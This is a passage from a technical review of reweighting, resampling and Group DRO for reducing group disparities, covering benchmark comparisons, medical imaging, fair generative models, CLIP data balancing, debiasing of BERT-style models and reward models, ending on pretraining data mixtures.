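On the six demographic datasets, the worse-off group averaged 79.9 with ERM, 79.7 with Group DRO, 79.6 with resampling and 78.7 with deep feature reweighting. Random augmentation was the only method that improved both groups on all seven datasets.

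Deep feature reweighting also beat ERM for both groups on all seven datasets in the validation data, but on only two in the test data. It usually fits the last layer to validation data, which may explain why it performed better on that data.

The groups in this table combine all labels, so the Waterbirds row shows little of the shortcut's effect. On an equalised odds score where higher is fairer, resampling raised the Waterbirds score from 66.5 to 90.9, and deep feature reweighting raised it to 97.8. The same two methods left the CelebA score at about 82. Rebalancing therefore corrected the artificial link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, but not the gap between men and women in CelebA.

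Tan and colleagues also tested open vision-language models from 2024 and 2025, which answer questions about images, without training them further. Larger models were more accurate on average but not reliably fairer. The average accuracy gap between groups was 10.1 points for the Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters and 11.1 points for the one with 90 billion. Switching model families made more difference than changing size. They did not apply reweighting to these models.

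### A stronger baseline

An earlier comparison had already shown that the size of the gains depends heavily on the baseline. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on the four common test datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, even for methods that train without group labels.

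ERM did much better on the two image datasets than in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, so Group DRO's lead shrank.

| Dataset | ERM, earlier | Group DRO, earlier | ERM, Idrissi | Group DRO, Idrissi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 79.7% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 67.6% | 78.0% |

Group DRO's gain fell from 41.1 to 7.2 points on CelebA and from 27.7 to 1.6 points on Waterbirds. The wider search and the choice of stopping point probably account for much of the drop.

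Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 74.1% for Just Train Twice, 76.2% for upsampling the rare classes, 78.4% for upsampling the small groups, 78.8% for a group-balanced subset and 80.5% for Group DRO. Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averaged 81.3%, the same as upsampling the small groups and slightly less than the group-balanced subset. Only about 7% of MultiNLI examples contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut there is mild. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that when a shortcut is mild, balancing loses too much useful data to be worthwhile, while Group DRO can adjust more flexibly.

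Training on the balanced subset was also faster, taking 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for Group DRO. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on the parameters, it lost 1.5 points, while upsampling groups lost 12.0 and Group DRO lost 10.3. This fits the theory that the effect of example weights fades in large networks unless regularisation preserves it.

### Which kinds of imbalance the methods correct

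Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 combinations of settings for each algorithm and trained more than 10,000 models in total. To separate the causes of poor performance, they split an input x into core features, which determine the label y, and attributes a, such as the background:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

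They assume that the first factor is the same in training and testing. The second changes if an attribute is linked to the label or is rare in the training data, and the third changes if a class is rare. The worst case is an attribute that never appears in the training data.

They then trained a network's features and its final classifier separately, balancing the data for one or the other. The table shows the improvement in worst-group accuracy over ERM.

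| Problem in the training data | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare class | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attribute | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Missing attribute | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The methods therefore help with shortcuts and rare classes, but hardly help when a group is merely small. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with a rare class as well as rare attributes, class-balanced resampling raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%. On MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset, where the main problem is rare attributes, the same method lowered it from 68.6% to 67.5%. This difference may explain why Tan and colleagues found little benefit for demographic groups, although they did not separate the causes of bias in their datasets.

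A gain in worst-group accuracy can also come with more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 60 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while another finds 80 and raises 180. If the groups are the ill and the healthy, the second model has higher worst-group accuracy, 80% against 60%. But only 31% of the patients it flags are ill, compared with 75% for the first.

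### Choosing a model without group labels

Choosing settings by average accuracy can cancel the gains from reweighting. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings this way, the seven methods lost 10 to 24 points of worst-group accuracy.

On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for stopping training that need no group labels. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points below when stopping at the highest overall accuracy.

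| Rule | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Overall AUC | −12.2 | −10.4 | −8.2 | −8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −13.7 | −15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy works because the group with the lowest accuracy is often in the class with the lowest accuracy, as blond men are on CelebA. It would not reveal a disparity between groups that is the same in every class. If a model were 95% accurate for men and 85% accurate for women in both classes, and each class had equal numbers of men and women, both classes would have an accuracy of 90%.

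Group labels do not solve the problem if the validation set contains too few minority examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately used little data and kept the shortcut as strong in the validation set as in the training set. They found that model selection and tuning became unreliable. Methods that identify the feature a network relies on and correct for it generally did better than Group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The most consistent method added altered copies of the training images to break the link between the shortcut and the label.

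### When class balancing fails

The effect of class balancing depends on the technique and the length of training. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues tested three techniques with standard settings, training on CelebA for about three times as long as usual. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling or upweighting the rare class improved worst-group accuracy at first, but accuracy eventually collapsed to about the level of training without balancing. They think the networks overfitted the minority group within the rare class. On CelebA, upsampling draws each photo of a blond person, including the few of blond men, 5.7 times as often as each other photo.

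Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse. On CelebA, it also raised the share of blond men in the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. But worst-group accuracy fell on Waterbirds, where discarding would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined subsetting and upsampling. They discarded examples from the larger class until it was two or three times the size of the smaller one, then upsampled the smaller class to make up the difference. The combination did best on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while subsetting alone remained best on CelebA (74.1%). On all three datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same best method as selecting with group labels.

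Idrissi and colleagues advised against class-balanced subsets, which averaged 69.6% in their tests, below ERM. They got good results with upsampling, but they used group labels to choose among 50 combinations of settings and to decide when to stop training, so they could avoid the collapse. A developer without those labels may not be able to avoid it.

The balancing method also changes the effect of model size. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, which is small by current standards. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted all the training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, greater size made no difference or lowered that accuracy. When they repeated Pham and colleagues' Waterbirds tests with class balancing, larger networks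 gained much more.

### Groups that do not match the cause

A method can also fail because it balances the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Resampling by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, which were more common in one sex. When they balanced the test data for drains and wires, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

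Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with this pattern, including one in which a pacemaker was the shortcut for diagnosing fluid around the lungs. The two sexes were equally common, but the shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of examples for one sex and 80% for the other. They then trained 306 models using four methods, including resampling and Group DRO, and up to 15 ways of dividing the examples into groups.

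Weighting by sex helps little with such data. Weighting the sexes equally leaves the shortcut correct in 87.5% of examples, as before, and putting all the weight on one sex lowers this only to 80%. Weighting the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis equally lowers it to 50%, which removes the overall correlation. In the experiments, some groupings did much better than ERM, which applies no mitigation, and others did worse. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap between two groups does not justify balancing those groups. Balancing something other than sex may be the best way to make a model fair to both sexes.

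### Medical imaging

Alloula and colleagues cite *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for fairness in medical imaging, among several comparisons in which bias mitigation methods gave inconsistent results and often failed to beat ERM. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) also asked whether the methods affect how well a model's uncertainty identifies its mistakes. If doctors review the uncertain cases, the remaining predictions should be accurate for every group.

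They compared ordinary training, a balanced subset and Group DRO on skin lesions, brain tumours and a score for Alzheimer's disease. For each model, they removed the most uncertain predictions step by step and measured the gap between groups on the rest:

$$FG_\tau = \big|\,EM_\tau(\text{group } 0) - EM_\tau(\text{group } 1)\,\big|$$

EM is the task's performance measure, such as accuracy, and τ is the highest uncertainty allowed. If the uncertainty estimates are good, the gap should shrink as τ falls, and performance should not drop.

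On skin lesions, ordinary training left a large gap between patients under 60 and those aged 60 or over, but the gap shrank as the researchers removed uncertain predictions. With the balanced subset, the gap was smaller at first, but accuracy was lower for both age groups. The gap then grew as they removed uncertain predictions, because the model made high-confidence errors more often for one age group than for the other. Group DRO was slightly more accurate than ordinary training, but its gap started high and did not disappear for every type of lesion.

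Models do worse on small brain tumours than on large ones. Balancing the training set again narrowed the initial gap for whole tumours, but the gap again widened as uncertain predictions were removed. The balanced set had only 60 scans, compared with 198 for the other methods, so the loss of data may have caused part of the problem.

More recent medical studies also found limits to reweighting. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, replaced the last layer of a chest X-ray network with a set of decision trees. This reduced disparities by sex, age and race at least as much as reweighting and other methods that retrain the full network, with far less computation. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) compared reweighted sampling with a penalty for violating equalised odds, both applied to models that reconstruct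 images before diagnosis. The penalty did slightly better, but it reduced sex bias by a median of only 16.5%.

### Why the figures do not line up

The table shows the three broadest comparisons. The scores are averages for the worst or worse-off group across all the datasets in each study.

| | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, including ERM | 7 | 20 | 14 |
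| Datasets | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Tuning | 50 settings | 16 settings | Separate search for each dataset |
| Group labels | Validation; also training for some methods | None | Training and validation |
| ERM | 73.5 | 59.9 | 80.5 |
| Resampling | 78.4 | 64.3 | 80.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 64.5 | 80.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | – | 66.2 | 80.2 |

A single row can cover different methods. Without group labels, Yang and colleagues could only balance classes, so their "Group DRO" protects the worst class. The studies also differ in how they define groups. Idrissi and colleagues defined them by label and attribute together, while Tan and colleagues scored each attribute group as a whole, which averages rare failures with many successes. The CelebA task differs too, since one study predicts blond hair and another predicts wavy hair.

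Tuning can affect results more than the choice of method does. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.9% in tests by Jain and colleagues, 69.1% in tests by Yang and colleagues, and 85.5% in tests by Idrissi and colleagues. This range is wider than the gains most methods achieved in any one study.

Papers that copy figures from earlier work carry these differences into their own comparisons. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.2% on Waterbirds for its own method and 78.6% for Group DRO, a figure taken from Yang and colleagues. The 12.6-point lead would disappear if the comparison used the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues originally reported for Group DRO.

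### What the standard datasets leave out

Tan and colleagues warn that Waterbirds can make fairness methods look better than they are. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness there but not on the demographic datasets, where differences between people are subtler than a mismatch between a bird and its background. Idrissi and colleagues found that training on a balanced subset of just 224 Waterbirds images gave the best result of any method they tested. They suggest that either the task is too easy or the methods that keep all the data make poor use of it.

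The wrong labels in Waterbirds could also affect training, since one training group has only 56 images. In the test set, wrong labels make correct predictions count as mistakes. Differences of a point or two between the best methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

The usual versions of these datasets have only four or six groups, based on one attribute that researchers already know. People belong to many groups at once, and broad categories can hide large differences. Alloula and colleagues cite a study of clinical risk models in which performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. Jo and colleagues list other conditions that recent work has begun to test, including several shortcuts at once, weak shortcuts, changes within a minority group and groups missing from the training data.

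## Does reweighting work when there is no label to predict?

Loss-based methods such as Just Train Twice find neglected examples by checking which ones a classifier gets wrong. An image generator doesn't predict labels, and its training loss can be high just because an image is complicated. So the weights have to come from another source, such as a second dataset with the right balance, an estimate of how rare each example is, or known attributes.

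### Weights from a reference set

Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, combine a large biased dataset with a smaller reference dataset that has the desired balance. Neither needs group labels. Nobody can compute a photograph's probability under either distribution, which the importance weight requires, but a classifier that learns to tell the two datasets apart can estimate the ratio. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that an image x came from the reference set, then

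$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{bias}}(x)} = \gamma\,\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

where γ is the number of biased images per reference image in the classifier's training. It is 1 if the classifier sees equal numbers of each.

Suppose women appear in 90% of the biased images and 50% of the reference images. The ideal weights are then 0.56 for women and 5 for men, as in the earlier 90/10 example. If the datasets differ only in their proportions of women and men, a perfect classifier gives an image of a woman a 36% chance of coming from the reference set and an image of a man an 83% chance. The formula converts these probabilities into the ideal weights. The generator then trains on both datasets, with these weights on the biased images and a weight of 1 on the reference images.

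Choi and colleagues also calculated how well a perfect classifier would do, assuming that the datasets differ only in their mix of groups and that the groups do not overlap. In the 90/10 case, its cross-entropy loss would be 0.591, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Their trained classifier reached 0.605. With four groups, defined by sex and black hair, the trained classifier reached 0.654 and a perfect one would reach 0.619, so training achieved only about half of the possible improvement over guessing. In both tests the reference set was as large as the biased one, which makes the estimate easier.

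### Results by size of reference set

Choi and colleagues trained BigGAN, an image generator, on CelebA faces, with reference sets 10% to 100% as large as the biased dataset. They measured the distance between the group shares in the generated images and in the reference set. The table shows how much the weights reduced this distance, averaged over the reference sizes. The conditional generator trains with a marker showing which dataset each image came from.

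| Biased dataset | Reduction against equal weights | Reduction against a conditional generator |
|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% women | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Four groups | 32.5% | 4.4% |

In samples of 100 faces from the 90% setting, a separate classifier counted 67 women with equal weights and 52 with importance weights. Image quality was slightly lower with importance weights. A generator trained on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces. Choi and colleagues warn that better balance between groups can come with less variety within them, because the generator learns the upweighted group from few images. They also measured the results with the separate classifier, which was only about 88% accurate on the four groups.

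*Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na et al., 2024) applied the same weights to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Performance was measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the features of generated and real images are more alike. The real images were balanced, so both poor image quality and a skewed mix raise the FID. The table shows results on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are rare, for different sizes of the reference set relative to the biased set.

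| Training | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 16.47 | 11.56 | 10.77 | 5.19 |
| Both sets, equal weights | 12.99 | 10.75 | 8.45 | 7.35 |
| Both sets, classifier weights | 15.79 | 11.45 | 8.19 | 4.28 |
| Both sets, Kim and colleagues' method | 11.51 | 8.08 | 5.59 | 4.06 |

The classifier weights helped only with the two larger reference sets. They did worse than equal weights in nine of 12 combinations of dataset, bias and reference size. They did better on CelebA's own imbalance in sex and hair colour, with a reference set 5% the size of the dataset. Women with black hair made up 13.0% of the images from a model trained without the reference set and 17.1% with the weights, against a target of 25%. Training on the reference set alone gave 19.3%, but with a worse FID than the weights (2.82 against 2.43).

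### When the classifier is overconfident

With few reference images, a classifier can separate the datasets too confidently. In a test on faces, Kim and colleagues found that more than 75% of the images in the biased dataset had weights below 0.01. If a picture of a man should have a weight of 5 but the classifier gives it a 1% chance of coming from the reference set, its weight is 0.01, which is 500 times too small. Training then hardly uses the biased dataset, which explains why training with the weights often did little better than training on the reference set alone.

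Choi and colleagues recommend checking the classifier's calibration on held-out images. About 80% of the images it rates as 80% likely to be reference images should be reference images. If they are not, a developer can rescale the probabilities. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient, because a classifier that is given equal numbers of images from each dataset and always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives every image the same weight.

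Kim and colleagues make the ratio easier to estimate by using the noise in diffusion training. Noise makes the two datasets look more alike, so the classifier becomes less overconfident. They estimate a separate ratio w_t for each noise level t and use it twice in the loss for a noisy image x_t made from a clean image x_0:

$$\lambda(t)\,w_t(x_t)\,\big\|\,s_\theta(x_t,t) - \nabla \log p(x_t \mid x_0) - \nabla \log w_t(x_t)\,\big\|^2$$

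Here s_θ is the model's estimate of how to change the noisy image to make it more likely, λ(t) sets how much each noise level counts, and w_t is the weight. The last term corrects the target by moving it away from the biased data and towards the reference data. Kim and colleagues prove that, when the ratios are exact, training with this loss is equivalent to training on the balanced distribution.

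The method had the lowest FID in every test, but the weights contributed little. With the 5% reference set on CIFAR-10, the FID was 12.99 with neither the new weights nor the correction, 13.27 with the weights alone, 11.62 with the correction alone and 11.51 with both. With the 25% set, adding the weights to the correction raised the FID from 5.43 to 5.59.

### Skewed reference sets and missing groups

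A skewed reference set can create an imbalance that the training data didn't have. In *The Benefits and Risks of Transductive Approaches for AI Fairness*, Razzak, Kirsch and Gal (2024) applied Choi and colleagues' method to training data with equal numbers of men and women, using a reference set with too few men. If women make up 90% of the reference set, the ideal weights are 1.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so men count for less in training. The FID for generated male faces was worse with a skewed reference set (7.2) than with a balanced one (6.17).

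As with any importance weights, the biased dataset must also include every kind of example found in the target distribution. If it contains no men, the generator can learn male faces only from the small reference set.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) studied demographic groups missing from chest X-ray training data in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*. The rarest combinations of age, sex and race in their training data had 47 to 92 images each, and many had none for the rarer diseases. They removed 16 combinations, eight at a time, and compared three diffusion models. One received the patient's demographics only in a text prompt. FairDiffusion, an earlier method, also adjusted the loss weights across demographic groups. Their own model, CompDiff, represented age, sex and race separately so that it could combine them in new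 ways.

CompDiff's images were on average the closest to real X-rays for all 16 missing combinations. Its average lead over FairDiffusion was 1.25 on a version of FID for medical images, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 2.57, so the difference could be due to chance. FairDiffusion beat the text-prompt model by about 1.1, even though its weights could not apply to patients missing from the training data. It may have learned more from patients who shared some of their attributes. When the training data included every combination, FairDiffusion did slightly worse than the text-prompt model on the same measure (8.85 against 8.62), while CompDiff scored 6.64.

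### Sampling rare regions of a latent space

A developer without a reference set can estimate which examples are rare. *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2019) does this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few latent variables and then reconstructs the image from them. Some of the variables came to represent skin tone, hair or the direction of the face, although nobody had labelled these features.

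At each epoch, the method makes a histogram Q̂_i of each latent variable z_i over the training images. It then samples image x with probability

$$W(x) \propto \prod_i \frac{1}{\hat Q_i(z_i(x)) + \alpha}$$

where α limits the correction. Suppose half of the faces fall in one bin of a variable and 5% in another. With α at 0.01, the method draws a face from the rare bin 8.5 times as often as one from the common bin. With α at 0.1, it draws it 4 times as often. The factors multiply across variables, so at the lower setting a face that is rare in two such ways is about 72 times as likely to be drawn as one that is common in both.

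The method still needs some labels, because the same network also learns to classify images as faces or non-faces, and the resampling applies only to the faces. Amini and colleagues trained it on 200,000 faces from CelebA and 200,000 other images, setting aside a fifth for validation, and tested it on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from African and European countries. With the strongest correction, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 97.4%, and its variance between four groups defined by sex and skin tone fell from 28.8 to 9.4, or from about 5.4 to 3.1 points in standard deviation.

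Accuracy rose most for darker-skinned men and stayed almost constant for lighter-skinned men, so this was not levelling down. A gap remained, which Amini and colleagues attribute to the small number of darker-skinned men in the training data. Every test photograph contained a face, so these figures do not show whether false detections increased. The faces with the highest sampling probability also included people wearing hats or glasses and people in shadow, so rare features are not always linked to a protected attribute.

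### Filtering the generated images

Weights can also apply to a finished generator's output. Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Generative Modeling*, sort generated images into categories and discard some from those that are too common. If category i has a target share p_i and the generator produces it with share p′_i, they keep each of its images with probability

$$\frac{p_i/p'_i}{\max_j\, p_j/p'_j}$$

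If a generator produces 80% women and the target is 50%, the ratios are 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. The method keeps all the images of men and a quarter of the images of women, so it generates 2.5 images for each one it keeps. It requires no retraining, but it cannot restore a group that the generator never produces. A group can disappear when a developer optimises for image quality. In one test, a method that searches for better-looking images reduced the share of Black faces from 4.6% to zero.

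Zameshina and colleagues wanted to restore the original group shares without using the protected attribute. They measured the loss of diversity as 1 minus the lowest ratio of a group's new share to its original share. For example, if the worst-affected group falls from 20% to 12% of the images, the loss is 0.4. When they filtered by four scores from an ethnicity classifier, the method removed 72% of the loss on average, but these scores are close to group labels. When they filtered by features from an emotion classifier, the average loss fell only 8%, from 0.431 to 0.395. This was the best of 19 settings, three of which slightly increased the loss.

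The weak result is expected, because correcting the mix of facial expressions leaves the mix of ethnicities unchanged if the two are independent.

More recent work also changes how trained diffusion models generate images. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that these models can amplify the bias in their training data, and that changing the sampler, the procedure that removes noise, can reduce it. *Debias Anything* (2026) adds a small network that predicts the features of the finished image while the image is still being denoised. A user describes an attribute in a sentence and chooses the proportions for each batch of images. The paper identifies only one earlier debiasing method that uses no information about the attribute. That method finds clusters of images and can set proportions only for those clusters, which may not match the groups a developer cares about.

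### Balancing image–text data

CLIP, a 2021 model, learns to match images with their captions. Developers use its representations for many tasks, so there is no single label on which to measure errors. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image–text pairs, to study how balancing the data affects them.

They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a tendency to favour one group without evidence, such as rating "man" above "woman" for a picture of an object. Association bias is a link between a group and something else, such as men and the word "pilot". Their method looks for weights q that satisfy

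$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,]\big| \le \epsilon_R, \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r\,]\big| \le \epsilon_D$$

where s_k is 1 if a pair shows or mentions group k, π_k is that group's target share, and y_r is 1 if the pair involves occupation r. The left condition balances the groups overall and the right one balances them within each occupation. With 80 female nurses, 20 male nurses and a target of 50%, each woman must have a quarter of the weight of each man. The weights here are between 0 and 1, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use them as the probability of keeping a pair, so the method is a form of subsetting. They kept about 90% of the data. Models had predicted the sexes and occupations from the images and text, much as Agarwal and colleagues used predicted labels to choose images for annotation.

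Balancing reduced both kinds of bias. Removing the link between sex and related objects, such as computers and briefcases, reduced representation bias further in some models. But it left more association bias than balancing occupations alone did, probably because the method could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last in training, so balancing the data for the final 10% of training was enough to correct it. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of when. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the data from the start.

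Balancing made the models more accurate at classifying images but less accurate at matching them with captions. Balancing had removed many images of people, who are rare in the usual classification tests but appear in more than 40% of the images in one of the caption tests. Caption matching did not get worse with SigLIP, a later version of CLIP, trained on pairs whose text described the image well.

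| SigLIP | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest occupation gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest occupation gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest occupation gap, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy without further training | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Correct COCO caption in the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

Each gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model matches an occupation to a picture of a man and how often it matches it to a picture of a woman. Even after balancing, the largest gaps were between 20 and 34 points. The effects of weighting and balancing are more likely to last here than in Byrd and Lipton's small-scale experiments, because these models train on most of their examples only once or a few times and do not fit them all.

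Balancing during pretraining also avoids a problem that *$A^2$* (2026) raises for self-supervised vision models, which learn features from images without labels. *$A^2$* argues that Group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining act only after a spurious feature has entered the representation. Its method changes the input to keep the feature out.

### Conditions for success without a label

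The cases in which reweighting clearly helped have several conditions in common:

- The training data contain every group that the model should represent, with enough examples to show its variety.
- The developer has something that varies with group membership, such as a reference set, a related variable or predicted attributes.
- The target balance is the one the developer wants, which a skewed reference set would not provide.
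- The weights are accurate enough to leave most of the data with some influence.

A developer can check the last condition before training the generator by looking at the distribution of weights. If most are close to zero, as in Kim and colleagues' test on faces, the large dataset will contribute almost nothing. After training, checking whether the groups are balanced still requires group labels, or a classifier that predicts them for the generated images.

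## What does reweighting do for language models?

A language model learns by predicting hidden or upcoming words, so its training text needs no separate labels, and a developer can weight the loss on any sentence or document. The effect of reweighting depends on how developers define the groups. A few studies group sentences by demographic topic, such as gender or religion, and only these studies measure social disparities directly. Others group text by source, such as web text and code, or by difficulty.

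### Sentences about demographic groups

In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) tried to reduce stereotyping in BERT and three similar models, which predict hidden words in a sentence. They fine-tuned the models on template sentences that describe people. For example, the model had to predict the word "dads" in a question about middle-aged dads. The main dataset had 53,215 sentences about gender, 40,737 about race and 63,124 about religion.

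The groups are therefore topics. Sentences about women and sentences about men both belong to the gender group, so an equal loss on all three topics would not mean that the model treats women and men equally.

Their method, RobustDebias, does not use the topics directly as groups:

1. An autoencoder sorts the sentences into six hidden groups by their features. Its own training gives rarer topics more weight.
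2. Within each hidden group, the method averages the k largest losses, with k set to 6.
3. The model trains on the group with the highest average:

$$L = \max_g \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell^{\,g}_{(i)}$$

where ℓ₍₁₎, ℓ₍₂₎ and so on are the group's losses from largest to smallest. By this formula, a batch of 32 sentences trains the model on at most six of them. The paper's text also describes averaging over all the groups, so the exact objective is unclear.

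Gandhi and colleagues used three measures of bias. StereoSet's stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model rates a stereotypical completion as more likely than an anti-stereotypical one. CrowS-Pairs makes a similar comparison between whole sentences. The ideal score on both is 50. SEAT measures whether the model's features link, for example, "husband" more closely than "wife" to "doctor", and its ideal score is 0. StereoSet also has a language score, which measures how often the model rates a meaningful completion as more likely than a nonsensical one. The table shows results for BERT, with SEAT and CrowS-Pairs scores in the order gender, race, religion.

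| Training | Stereotype score | Language score | SEAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.2 | 83.8 | 0.62, 0.62, 0.49 | 57.7, 62.4, 65.0 |
| Group DRO on topics | 59.8 | 84.7 | 0.57, 0.59, 0.38 | 57.3, 62.3, 62.9 |
| Hidden groups, no topic weights | 53.3 | 85.8 | 0.27, 0.39, 0.31 | 53.1, 54.2, 52.2 |
| RobustDebias | 52.3 | 85.4 | 0.25, 0.40, 0.22 | 52.3, 56.7, 50.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the hidden groups and the focus on large losses. Topic information added little, and the CrowS-Pairs score for race was worse with it. Across four models and three datasets, RobustDebias had a better stereotype score than ERM in all 12 cases and a better language score in ten. In the other two, both with ALBERT, the language score fell by about two points.

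The comparison with Group DRO may be unfair because the paper's formula for Group DRO multiplies each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch, which gives the ordinary average loss. The main tables also omit results for the models before fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell from them whether RobustDebias removed stereotypes or only added fewer than ERM did. The paper says in one place that each model was trained once and in another that the results average five runs.

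All three measures concern a model's preferences between words or sentences. If a company used BERT to sort job applications, a better stereotype score would not show that the system made fewer mistakes about women.

### Weights and penalties for preference data

Developers of chatbots usually train them further on human preferences. Raters compare two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score r. If r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, the reward model's loss is

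$$\ell = -\log p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Group robust preference optimisation, from 2024, does this with weights similar to Group DRO's, raising them for the groups whose preferences the model fits worst.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty for differences between groups:

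$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L(\phi) + \lambda^{\top} C(\phi)$$

Here φ are the reward model's parameters, C measures how far the difference between groups exceeds a set tolerance, and λ grows as long as the difference exceeds it. Groups can be defined by the people mentioned in a prompt or by the person asking. For demographic parity, the penalty compares the average of p across groups, where p measures how confidently the reward model agrees with the raters.

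Suppose this average is 0.8 for prompts about men and 0.6 for prompts about women. Group weights would put more emphasis on the prompts about women. The penalty would be zero if both averages were 0.8 or if both were 0.6. The ordinary loss discourages lowering the average for prompts about men to 0.6 but does not rule it out. As with other biased labels, neither approach corrects prejudice that the raters share.

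Choi and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining gap. Part of that limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's size, so making that part ten times smaller takes 100 times as many examples from that group. They also prove that fairness carries over from the reward model to the chatbot, and report less bias and fewer harmful responses in several language models.

In a test of predicting employment from census data, the demographic parity gap fell from 3.7 to 0.7 points without a loss of accuracy. The equalised odds gap fell from 11.2 to 7.3 points with the penalty designed to reduce it, but the 11.2 figure had a margin of error of 13.2 points. The test did not include a reweighting method, so it cannot show whether penalties work better than weights.

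### How developers weight data sources in pretraining

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses a very large collection of text. Developers divide the text into domains, usually by source or language, and choose how often to sample from each. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe the aim as finding the mixture of domains that gives the lowest loss on held-out text. Training a full model on every candidate mixture would cost too much, so developers use shortcuts.

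One common rule for multilingual models raises each domain's share p_i to a power:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

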